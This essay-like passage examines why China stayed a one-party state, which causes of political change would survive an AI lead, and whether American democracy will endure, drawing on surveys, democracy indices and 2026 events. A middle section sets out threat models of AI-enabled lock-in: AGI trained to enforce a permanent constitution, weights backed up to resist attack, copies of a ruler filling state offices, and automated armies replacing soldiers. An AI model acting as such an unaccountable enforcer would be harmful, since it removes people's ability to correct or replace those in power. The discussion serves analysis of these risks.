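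The party then made practical reforms. It introduced retirement ages and more orderly successions, whereas Communist leaders had traditionally left office by dying or losing a power struggle. It ran 2,800 party schools, where officials spent most of their time on subjects such as budgeting and auditing. It rebuilt local branches and recruited from groups it had once treated as enemies. Discipline inspectors punished about 110,000 officials a year for corruption and other offences. Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, had argued in 2003 that changes of this kind made the regime resilient, because it could now replace its leaders and promote competent people without destructive infighting.

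The party became more careful after protesters brought down the governments of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan in the "color revolutions" of 2003 to 2005. Chinese leaders believed Western-backed organizations were behind the protests. They delayed a law that would have given such groups more freedom, watched those with foreign ties more closely, and cracked down on human rights groups with American funding.

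Xi drew a more ideological lesson from the Soviet collapse. China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013) quotes leaked remarks in which he complained that the Soviet army stood aside in 1991 because it no longer answered to the party. He said the Soviet party had more members than China's in proportion to the population, but "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist".

In April 2013, five months after Xi took over, the party's General Office sent officials a secret notice on the dangers of Western ideas. ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation. Document No. 9, as people came to call it, lists seven false trends:

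- constitutional democracy
- "universal values"
- civil society
- unrestrained free markets
- Western ideas of journalism
- "historical nihilism", or attacks on the party's account of its past
- doubts about whether China's reforms are still socialist

Under the second heading, officials were to reject the claim that economic reform is "just a process of gradually accepting universal rights", which is very close to what supporters of engagement had hoped was happening. ChinaFile's editors were unsure at the time whether the notice reflected the views of the whole leadership or only a faction. According to its text, the central leadership had approved it, and the arrests of lawyers and closures of independent groups over the next few years closely matched its list.

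### A forecast that helped to defeat itself

A self-defeating forecast becomes less likely to come true because people hear it and act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an example in 1936. Karl Marx had predicted that workers under capitalism would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organized in response, and their unions helped to raise wages.

China's leaders knew of the prediction that growth would liberalize the country. They had the most to lose if it came true, and they controlled the police, the schools and the press. Suppose a one-party state has a 50 percent chance of becoming a democracy within twenty years if its rulers do nothing to prevent it. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rulers will see the danger and take countermeasures that halve it, the right forecast is 30 percent (0.8 × 25 plus 0.2 × 50). A forecaster who studied only countries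 whose rulers had not seen the danger would put the chance too high, at 50 percent.

Mao, Deng and Document No. 9 all cited the American forecast that China would liberalize as a reason for vigilance. But the party would probably have acted much the same if Clinton had never mentioned freedom. Its later leaders had seen the crowds in Tiananmen Square and the end of the Soviet Union, which frightened them more than any American speech could have. They were responding to the evidence behind the forecast rather than to the forecast itself. American leaders could not have avoided the problem by keeping quiet, but their promises that trade would change China made it easier for hardliners to present lawyers and journalists as foreign agents.

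American military power may have had a similar effect. In Persuasion's *Why China Didn't Liberalize*, the columnist Noah Millman argues that NATO's expansion and the wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Libya alarmed China's leaders and led Chinese people to associate democracy with American dominance. This is plausible for the years after 1999, but the party had already crushed the democracy movement in 1989.

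### How much depended on Xi

Some people who worked for reform inside China think the outcome could have been different. One of them, who wrote about this for ChinaFile, persuaded officials in Buyun, a township in Sichuan province, to let residents directly elect their local government leader in 1998. More than 6,000 people voted. In 2005 he helped the city of Wenling open its budget to public comment. He blames the retreat from reform since then on struggles within the party and thinks engagement had little to do with it.

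The 1980s offer better evidence for this view, because reformers then held the party's highest post. Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang loosened controls on universities and the press, and in 1987 Zhao proposed separating the party from the day-to-day work of government. Party elders removed Hu in 1987 and Zhao in 1989. Zhao's opposition to martial law shows that the leadership was divided. If Deng had sided with Zhao, China might have had a freer press and stronger courts by the 1990s.

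A Hoover Institution press release presents the opposite view. It announces an essay by Cai Xia, a dissident who had taught at the party's main school, and quotes the political scientist Larry Diamond's conclusion that party leaders never saw cooperation with America as more than "a temporary tactic". That may be true of Deng, who wanted foreign capital without foreign political influence, but it is hard to reconcile with the fate of Zhao, who spent his last fifteen years under house arrest.

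Xi made a difference. In his first decade, discipline inspectors punished or investigated more than 4.7 million people. If the two counts are comparable, the yearly rate was around four times what Shambaugh had reported. Yang finds that local officials now win promotion more by carrying out central policy loyally and less by trying new things. Xi also abandoned the regular successions the party had adopted partly to avoid the Soviet Union's mistakes. In 2008, Shambaugh had counted regular successions among China's main advantages, and he could imagine the country's eight small approved parties contesting elections within about twenty years.

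But the tightening began before Xi. The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022) dates it to 2008, when protests were multiplying, and the global financial crisis and the Arab uprisings of 2011 added to the leadership's fears. The government before Xi's was not liberal, and senior party figures had chosen him as the next leader in 2007. Some of them may have wanted a stronger leader.

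The party's explanation of the Soviet collapse also changed with its leadership. In *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, Martin Dimitrov notes that Chinese scholars in the 1990s studied economic failure, ethnic conflict and military spending, whereas under Xi the accepted explanation became ideological decay. Dimitrov thinks this change reflected the party's priorities at home. No new discovery about the Soviet Union prompted it. Deng had used the same collapse to argue for opening the economy, so knowing that the party would draw lessons from it was not enough to predict which lessons.

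### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Most surveys suggest that the regime had broad public support as China grew richer, which may make it less fragile than if only force were holding back a demand for democracy. Edward Cunningham, Anthony Saich and Jesse Turiel of Harvard reported the results of eight rounds of interviews with more than 30,000 people between 2003 and 2016. Satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, was much lower but rose faster, from 44 to 70 percent. Local officials tend to get blamed for the unpopular policies they carry out.

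Survey answers about democracy are harder to interpret. The Asian Barometer, a regional polling project, has found that large majorities of Chinese people approve of democracy, but many also say that China already has a good deal of it. They often use the word to mean a government that looks after its people, with or without competing parties. Many also distrust American motives. In a 2005 poll of city residents by the *Global Times*, a party-owned newspaper, 49 percent thought that the United States criticized China's human rights record to destabilize the country.

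Optimism has faded more recently. In surveys between 2004 and 2014, most people said hard work paid off. When Scott Rozelle, Michael Alisky and Martin Whyte reported on the same questions in 2023, far fewer agreed, and more blamed the economic and political system for a lack of opportunity. This is a warning for a party whose legitimacy depends on its performance, though being disappointed with the system is very different from wanting elections.

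Fear distorts people's answers to survey questions about the party. Researchers can reduce this distortion with a list experiment, in which half the respondents see a few harmless statements and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as support for the party. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a personal view. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent support the party. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published two such experiments in 2024. About 90 percent of people said they supported the party when asked directly, compared with between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments. The researchers think the true figure could be lower still.

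Even 50 percent support would be high for many elected governments, so fear is probably not all that keeps the party in power. The trends are harder to trust. If people became more afraid after 2012, some of the rise in reported satisfaction could reflect caution. The growing pessimism in 2023 is more convincing because people expressed it even though complaining had become riskier.

Even honest answers would not reliably show how people might behave in a crisis. The economist Timur Kuran argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because East Europeans had hidden their views from one another until they saw others protesting. The party also shapes what people believe. According to Yang, the high school curriculum of the 2000s made students more sceptical of markets and more supportive of state intervention in the economy, and their stated views remained changed for years.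 Public values in China are therefore partly a result of one-party rule, so forecasters cannot treat them as an independent force that will eventually change it.

### Structure, strategy and chance

The explanations differ in what they would have let a forecaster predict. If structure mattered most (the party's control of the army, jobs and organizations), a forecaster in 2000 should have compared China with other communist states that had made their own revolutions, more than with countries with similar incomes. Vietnam and Laos are the closest matches. Both began opening their economies in 1986 and have since grown quickly and changed leaders several times, and both have remained one-party states without needing a leader like Xi Jinping. However, they are poorer than China, and their leaders also studied the Soviet collapse, so the comparison cannot show whether structure or strategy kept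 these parties in power.

Even the strongest one-party state depends on leaders who want to preserve it. The Soviet Communist Party controlled the army, the secret police and nearly every job, and had far fewer private businesses to worry about than China's party. Gorbachev loosened its control anyway, and it lost power within seven years of his taking office. Outsiders could not have known in 1984 what he would do.

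The party's strategy helps explain why village elections, the internet and private business, which each looked like a first step toward liberalization, did not build on one another. Officials kept what was useful for growth or government and blocked what might help an opposition. A forecaster who expected this would have given less weight to every promising sign, because the party could see the same signs and respond to them.

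Structure and strategy together explain the absence of democracy fairly well. No Chinese leader since 1989 has allowed a rival party, and there is little reason to think a different leader in 2012 would have. Chance matters much more for political liberalization under one-party rule. With someone else in charge, China might today have more active courts, a more critical press and a leader who stepped down on schedule. In 2000 a careful observer could have said that one-party rule would probably last, but had no good way of knowing how harsh it would be.

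## Which causes of political change would remain after an AI lead

Closed regimes have usually opened because workers went on strike, soldiers refused to shoot, leaders quarrelled, miscalculated or died, a new generation wanted something different, or a foreign rival pulled ahead. A government with a lasting lead in AI, whether in China, the United States or elsewhere, might no longer need to worry about some of these. How its values developed would depend on which causes of change remained.

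### How small yearly chances add up

Suppose a closed regime has a 2 percent chance of opening in any given year, close to the average that Przeworski and Limongi found for dictatorships becoming democracies. The chance that it is still closed after 100 years is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. If AI cut the yearly chance of opening to 0.1 percent, that figure would rise to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

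Removing most of the causes of change would not be enough to get from one figure to the other. If AI halved the 2 percent annual risk of the regime ending, the regime would have a 37 percent chance of lasting the century. If AI cut the risk by four fifths, that chance would be 67 percent, and the few remaining causes would still leave a 33 percent chance of the regime ending.

If regimes had a 0.1 percent chance of opening each year, half would open within about 700 years. Any constant chance, however small, eventually leads to an opening. A regime is likely to last forever only if its yearly chance of opening keeps falling. If that chance started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the regime would have about an 82 percent chance of never opening. MacAskill's worry that rulers could use each spell in power to secure a longer one depends on such a decline.

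A regime's risk of falling rises around events such as a ruler's death, and nobody knows the true rates. Someone who thought annual risks of 2 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should give the regime about a 52 percent chance of lasting the century, which is of little use as a forecast.

The table gives a rough judgement of how advanced AI would affect each cause. We know from history that all of them have mattered, but we have much less evidence about how AI would change them.

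| Cause | Past example | Likely effect of advanced AI | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for workers and taxpayers | Polish strikes, 1980 | Much weaker if machines do most work | Comparison with oil states |
| Soldiers who refuse orders | Moscow, August 1991 | Much weaker if machines replace them | Reasoning only |
| Rulers' mistakes | Chile's referendum, 1988 | Probably weaker | Reasoning only |
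| Splits in the elite | Beijing, 1989 | Could go either way | Reasoning only |
| Leaders' deaths | Mao, 1976 | Unchanged unless rulers live much longer | Reasoning only |
| New generations | Soviet officials who grew up after Stalin | Weaker if rulers can design their successors | Reasoning only |
| Outside rivals | Soviet decline relative to the West | Weaker, because the leader is ahead | Follows largely from the definition of a lead |
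| Persuasion | Taiwan's opposition magazines | Could go either way | Some evidence from censorship |

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Rulers have often shared power because they needed something from the people they ruled. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a literature review by von Knebel (2026), examines which explanations for the rise of democracy would still hold if machines did most of the work and fighting. Industrial employers needed workers who could read, so mass schooling became worth paying for and workers gained bargaining power. Governments at war needed conscripts and taxes, and offered the vote in return. Most European countries adopted universal suffrage around the time of a major war.

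Automation would undermine both bargains. Strikers cannot put much pressure on an employer whose machines do the work, and a government that can tax data centres needs income tax less. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that owners of capital, skilled workers and labourers have depended on one another throughout history, and that AI and robots could end that dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to pay a basic income to people who lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

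Oil states offer the closest thing to evidence. Gulf monarchies have grown rich without becoming democratic, partly because oil revenue funds their governments and lets them buy support. Boix has also argued that elites fear democracy less when they can avoid heavy taxes by moving their wealth abroad, which owners of oil fields cannot do. Von Knebel thinks computing power and data might resemble oil. The comparison works better for data centres than for trained models, which their owners can copy to another country. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that can do without its people's labour does not always take away their vote.

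Soldiers could matter even more than workers. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Xi later complained that nobody had been man enough to resist the Soviet collapse. A government with armed drones and robot police would not need people willing to defend it. Engineers could build these machines to refuse unlawful orders, but only if the people in charge wanted them to.

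Rulers would still depend on people to some extent for a while. Von Knebel points out that drones may also reach ordinary citizens, which would make repression harder again, although terrorists would have them too. An automated army might also make coups easier in one respect. If a single command system controlled every weapon, plotters would need to capture only that system rather than win over thousands of officers.

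### Mistakes and quarrels at the top

Many rulers who lost power to democracy never meant to share it. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization, and used historians' accounts to judge how each came about. Theories in which rulers share power deliberately, to head off a revolution, raise an army or end a deadlock, fitted 22 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the definition. Rulers' mistakes contributed to between 67 and 85 percent. Some cases fell into both groups.

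These figures are a problem for von Knebel, who concentrates on transitions that rulers started or helped along and says that these have been the majority. If Treisman is right, ending rulers' need for workers and soldiers would remove the motive for reform in only a minority of past cases. But ending that need could also make many mistakes harmless to the ruler. France's King Louis-Philippe lost his throne in 1848 after underestimating the opposition, whereas a ruler with an automated army could make the same mistake and survive.

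AI might also prevent the mistakes that have led authoritarian rulers to lose power. Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity in Chile and lost a referendum. Leopoldo Galtieri led Argentina into a losing war. Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that were meant to strengthen the Soviet system but undermined it. MacAskill expects leaders with advanced AI to make fewer errors, because their advisers could take in more information and forecast further ahead. That seems plausible for Pinochet, who needed only an honest account of public opinion. It is less plausible for Spain, where Franco's regime trusted Juan Carlos to preserve the system but he helped dismantle it. Treisman found that secret democrats inside the regime contributed to between 7 and 12 percent of transitions to democracy.

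Treisman's study cannot show how much rulers would gain from better advice. It covers only cases where democracy arrived, so it leaves out rulers who blundered and stayed in power. A single scholar also judged the episodes knowing how each had ended, which makes mistakes easier to see. Good advice also helps only a ruler who is willing to hear it, and a dictator who punishes people for bringing bad news might prefer an AI system that reassured him.

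It is harder to judge whether quarrels within the elite would still cause political change. Surveillance would make it harder for a ruler's colleagues to plot, and a ruler who needed fewer generals and ministers would have fewer people to fear. But leaders would also have more to fight over, because control of the AI systems would be so valuable. China's elders won in 1989 because they controlled the army, and control of the computers might decide a future struggle in the same way.

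### Dead leaders and foreign rivals

Stalin's death in 1953 led to Nikita Khrushchev's attack on his legacy, and Mao's in 1976 opened the way for Deng's reforms. This pattern fits Treisman's finding that development usually brings a democratic breakthrough only after the ruler has gone. The economist Bryan Caplan studied totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, and concluded in *What the Future Holds* that "succession is the key to longevity". On this view, the most dangerous technologies are those that make succession easier to manage.

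Foreign rivals make succession harder for totalitarian regimes. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes Caplan's argument that these regimes softened because news arrived that people lived better elsewhere. A regime could shield its future leaders from this news, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. If it let them learn from the outside world, some would lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore considers movement towards a world government the great political danger, since there would be no other societies left to compare with.

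A durable AI lead could have much the same effect without a world government. The leading country would not have to study its rivals to keep up, and comparisons with them would favour it. Soviet officials who visited the West saw full shops, but officials from the leading country would see poorer places with older technology. If those places were freer, some visitors might envy them anyway, and others would conclude that freedom had held those places back.

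Leaders would still die, unless AI also led to medicine that greatly extended their lives. Their deaths might therefore continue to cause political change for decades after a government had stopped needing workers or soldiers. They would probably also make that government's future hard to predict, because successors with the same powers could want very different things.

### Persuasion

AI could help a government's critics as well as the government. Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* that widely available AI threatens regimes far more than the internet did, and that the Chinese Communist Party treats it as such a threat. China's leaders responded to the internet-enabled revolts in Egypt and Tunisia by investing more in online surveillance.

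Hammond may be right about the threat. Most of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment ignored foreign news until someone encouraged them to read it. A chatbot might bring up the same facts during a conversation about homework, but only if the government had not censored it. Officials could also use AI to write the kind of distracting comments they once had to post by hand.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it to watch and control everyone, or companies and private groups could become so capable that the state lost its authority. A government with a durable lead over foreign rivals could still lose its authority this way if private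 companies at home controlled the technology.

Persuasion can also work on the ruler. Gorbachev loosened the party's hold although none of his colleagues could have forced him to. AI would mostly reduce the power of workers, soldiers and foreign rivals to force a government to change. But a ruler who was persuaded to change course would be just as free to do so, and perhaps freer, since fewer people could block the change.

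### How values could outlast the people who hold them

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes technologies that could keep a regime's values fixed even if its leader had a change of heart or a new leader took over. The main one is an institution that AGI enforces. A government could make a constitution permanent in five steps.

1. It writes down the rules or values it wants to keep, in as much detail as it likes.
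2. Engineers train an AGI that understands this constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
3. The government gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country directly. Or every police and military AI might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building AI that does not, and refer unclear cases to the AGI.
4. Operators store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in several places so that no single attack can destroy it.
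5. They reload the original copy from time to time, to check that versions which have gone on learning still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American Constitution means. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

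Existing constitutions, including China's, are poor guides to how governments behave. If an AGI enforced a constitution, the wording adopted could matter for centuries. The government's behavior would be easier to forecast once the constitution was adopted, but much harder to forecast before then.

A second route is for rulers to live very long lives. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, so that there would be no succession and no rival faction. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a ruler in office indefinitely, though his colleagues could still remove him.

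A regime could also design its successors. MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, designing each generation to agree with the last would stop that improvement. This could happen even in a democracy, if most parents wanted children who shared their values.

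People might also learn to modify themselves. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible. Someone who made himself want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would not want to undo the change. MacAskill thinks self-modification would be easiest for digital minds, whose beliefs are stored in code or weights that a skilled engineer could edit.

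These arguments are about technologies that do not exist. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since made the case at length, but nobody has been able to test it.

The training step is the most doubtful. Developers cannot yet give AI systems goals reliably enough for a government to depend on them for centuries. If training gave the original AGI a mistaken understanding of the constitution, every backup would share the error, and comparing later versions with the original would preserve it. Rules must also be applied to situations that their writers did not foresee. Carvalho opens with Edmund Burke's warning that a state "without the means of some change" has no means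 of preserving itself.

Rulers would also have to want such a system, and few dictators have wanted a constitution that binds them too. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reconsider his values or give up power, but thinks this unlikely because the dictator would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed. His overall estimate is fairly moderate, as he expects the variance in how good the long-run future might be to fall by about a third this century.

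### What AI has done for autocrats so far

The best evidence on AI and autocratic rule concerns a much simpler technology, facial recognition in Chinese cities from the early 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of police contracts with reports of local unrest and found that police bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

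It is harder to tell whether the software reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used weather conditions such as thunder and rain, which helped to predict whether a protest would break out in a particular city when others were happening elsewhere in China. Where police had one standard deviation more AI (a large but not extreme difference between cities), weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had built up both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. AI bought by other government departments made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run cities buying more technology.

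The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. They measured local unrest, not the survival of the regime. Suppressing small protests may also harm leaders later by depriving them of early warnings.

Repression also helped the AI companies. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, the government's demand for control helped pay for innovation, which American officials in the 1990s had expected repression to hold back.

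Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will disappoint autocrats. They accept that it helps police find people already known to them, filter predictable content and sort leads. But they are skeptical of systems that search a whole population for future opponents, because any such system needs a threshold for deciding who is dangerous. If the police set it low, they harass innocent people and make new enemies, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents.

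The problem is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are real threats, and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. It will catch 99 of the 100, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged will be a threat. People also learn to avoid the signals the system relies on, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

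Governments with digital surveillance can still face mass protests. During the Covid pandemic, a Chinese app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that controlled where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. This made the system look like a tool of political control, and protests against the lockdowns broke out that November. In Iran, cameras that identified women without headscarves did not stop them from defying the dress code or prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

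Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say better AI cannot solve the problem. Their arithmetic depends on the error rate. If AI investigators checked everyone the first system flagged and were also right 99 percent of the time, about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people would remain flagged. A third check would leave almost no innocent people. This optimistically assumes that the checks make independent errors, since the same misleading evidence could fool all three. But advanced AI might be able to investigate 10,000 people in a city every month, which human police cannot do.

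Their point about dishonest data is stronger. Von Knebel thinks information processing is the democratic advantage that automation is most likely to erase, since AI could handle the mass of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. But AI cannot make local officials report honestly or frightened citizens say what they think. Governments also fail to use good information. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system that correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department responded late and inconsistently.

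The experience of China and Iran suggests that surveillance has so far helped autocrats without making them secure. Iran's government still needed men willing to shoot. If machines could do the shooting, a government would no longer have to predict dissent accurately, because the anger of people it wrongly accused would not threaten its rule. Automated force would therefore probably entrench a regime more than better surveillance would.

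### Would a secure government allow more freedom?

If a government did become impossible to overthrow, and everyone knew it, it might have less reason to repress people. The Chinese censors whom King, Pan and Roberts studied mainly deleted posts that could bring crowds into the street. If no crowd could threaten the government, censors would have little reason to delete such posts.

The same security would remove the fear of revolution, which is a strong reason for a government to make concessions. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, is said to have wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", as von Knebel notes. On this reasoning, an AI lead would make social liberalization, and perhaps some political liberalization, more likely, but democratization less likely.

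The more hopeful half of this argument has little support from history. Xi has become more repressive even as he has come to dominate the party. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people after he had defeated his main rivals. These cases do not refute the argument, because both men still had reason to fear a plot and so were not secure in the sense it requires. But they suggest that rulers can feel threatened long after outsiders think they are safe.

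Repression can also be an aim in itself. A government that wants to remake Uyghur culture, for example, may keep repressing Uyghurs even if it feels safe. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic, and some might enjoy tormenting their enemies.

A government would also have to get through an insecure period first. MacAskill expects very rapid AI progress to give rulers strong reasons to build surveillance quickly, partly to stop dangerous new weapons from spreading. If they then used AGI to make their emergency rules permanent, the rules could outlast the fears that led to them.

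Even if a secure government allowed more freedom, that freedom would be worth less than the kind people can defend. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still not free, because the master can stop being kind at any time. Citizens under a secure government would be in a similar position. Their speech would also achieve less. Press reports of Sun Zhigang's death helped end a detention system in 2003, but a government with nothing to fear could allow such reports and keep the system.

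People who can marry, travel, worship and argue as they like are much better off than people who cannot, even if they owe these freedoms to a ruler's goodwill. But outsiders could easily mistake such freedoms for democratization. Better civil liberties alone could raise China to Partly Free on Freedom House's scale, so a party that no longer feared its people could fulfill Rowen's forecast without ever letting them vote it out.

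## Whether America's political future is easier to predict

Americans' version of the forecast that China would liberalize is that a rich, old democracy will stay a democracy and keep correcting its own mistakes. Few people have argued for this forecast, because most took it for granted. It combines the claim that Americans will still be able to vote their rulers out with the claim that courts, legislators, journalists and voters will still catch and correct abuses of power. Either claim could turn out to be false while the other holds.

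### The odds of a collapse

Democracies like America's have very rarely failed. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) used records going back to the nineteenth century to estimate each country's risk of becoming an autocracy. Richer countries and those with longer experience of democracy were more likely to remain democracies. Treisman found little evidence that falling public support for democracy, or worse behaviour among politicians, had caused democracies to fail. According to the political science site Good Authority, his estimate of the yearly risk for the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and was below 1 in 3,000 by 2016.

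The political scientist Adam Przeworski has put the risk far lower, at 1 in 1.8 million. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* points out that a hundred or so democracies are too few to support so small an estimate. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has never happened in n tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by n. The rich democracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data lasted a combined 736 years without a failure, so the true risk could have been as high as about 1 in 250 a year. Later years without a failure would lower that limit.

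Freedom House offers a cruder comparison. Of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 kept that rating for the next twenty years. Losing the rating is a much smaller change than becoming an autocracy. The table shows what each figure would imply over a century if the risk stayed constant.

| Basis | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman's estimate for America in 2016 | under 1 in 3,000 | at least 97% |
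| Highest risk consistent with 736 years and no failures | about 1 in 250 | about 67% |
| Free countries losing that rating, 2005–2025 | about 1 in 150 | about 51% |

All three favour the view that America will remain a democracy over the next ten years, but they differ too much over a century to be useful.

Treisman's figures also show that such a model gives little warning. It put the risk in Germany in 1932, just before Hitler took power, at less than 3 percent, although that was 78 times the American figure. For Chile in 1972, a year before its coup, it put the risk at under 7 percent. A forecaster using the model would have expected both democracies to survive. The model relies on a country's income, growth, political history and neighbours, so its estimate for America would hardly change if a president began to defy the courts. Treisman warns that such forecasts hold only if the patterns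 of the past continue.

### What the 2026 midterms showed

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress from President Trump's party by wide margins. This is good evidence for the first part of the American forecast, because voters took power from a president's party while he was trying to extend his authority.

Four months earlier, many political scientists had doubted that elections were still fair. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 of them. In that survey, 55 percent said that the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, and 41 percent chose "unfair, tilted elections and weak checks". If a win of this size was twice as likely under fair rules as under tilted ones, someone who had thought there was a 41 percent chance that the elections were tilted should have lowered it to about 26 percent in November.

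It should not fall to zero, because opposition parties sometimes win tilted elections. Venezuela's opposition won the legislature in 2015, and the government then stripped it of its powers. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so a Democratic gain was likely in any case. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and nobody yet knows how the administration will respond to its investigations.

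Federalism helped keep the elections competitive, since the states run them and a president cannot simply order a different count. In the July survey, 94 percent of the experts were confident that their own state would count votes as intended. But the states also draw the electoral maps. Texas Republicans redrew theirs mid-decade to win more seats, and California Democrats responded with a new map of their own. Only 4 percent of the experts thought district boundaries across the country favoured neither party.

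The Supreme Court also ruled both for and against Trump in 2026. It upheld birthright citizenship and blocked his attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. But it let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies, overturning a 1935 precedent. Nine in ten of the experts called that ruling a threat to democracy.

Treisman saw a similar mixture outside the courts. In *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, an interview with Gultasli, he compared the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's case with that of a satirical show that offended Vladimir Putin in the early 2000s. Officials pressured the broadcaster in both cases. The Russian show ended, but Kimmel was back on air in about a week. Treisman was disappointed by how little Congress had resisted Trump, and thought it was too early to tell whether this was a passing challenge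 or a long decline.

### Falling scores

The second part of the forecast, about self-correction, looks weaker. America's Freedom House score fell 3 points in 2025, to 81 out of 100, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026). The score has fallen 12 points since 2005, more than that of any other country rated Free except Nauru and Bulgaria. Freedom House attributes the latest fall to paralysis in Congress, a president claiming more power to act alone, reprisals for political speech and weaker safeguards against corruption.

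The United States is still rated Free, and a country's score can usually fall to the low 70s before it loses that status. The United States would reach that level in about fifteen more years at its average pace of decline over the past twenty years, or in three years at its 2025 pace.

V-Dem, a Swedish institute that asks experts to score governments around the world, recorded a much steeper fall. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers civil liberties and limits on the executive as well as elections. The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that America scored 0.80 or more every year until 2017. V-Dem gave it 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025, ranking it 51st of 179 countries. This was by far the largest one-year drop in American history. Of the more than 25,000 yearly scores V-Dem has recorded for all countries since 1789, only 36 came after a bigger drop. The largest drop was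 in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral democracy, which still has free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains. The rating fell mainly because limits on the president, the rule of law and freedom of expression weakened.

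The phrase "over fifty years" also casts doubt on whether America is an old democracy. In Treisman's model, its long democratic history counts as protection. But by V-Dem's stricter standard, America became a liberal democracy only around 1970, after Black people in the South had regained the vote, so it has been one for only slightly longer than Spain.

Bright Line Watch's experts rated American democracy at 67 out of 100 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 and 60 in July 2026. They had recently given Mexico 60, Poland 63 and Britain 83.

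These scores don't contradict Treisman's estimate, because he was measuring the risk of a complete breakdown. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* also distinguishes collapse, which almost never happens in rich democracies, from decline, which does. Someone who predicted in 2015 that America would still hold competitive elections in 2026 was right, but would probably have been wrong to predict that its checks on the president would stay as strong.

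### Can the scores be trusted?

All three organizations rely on expert judgement, and critics doubt that the experts are neutral. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* makes this charge against Bright Line Watch. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports one episode that supports it. The experts' rating of American democracy fell after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A president who uses force without asking Congress may weaken a check on his own power, but some experts may have lowered their ratings only because they disliked the president.

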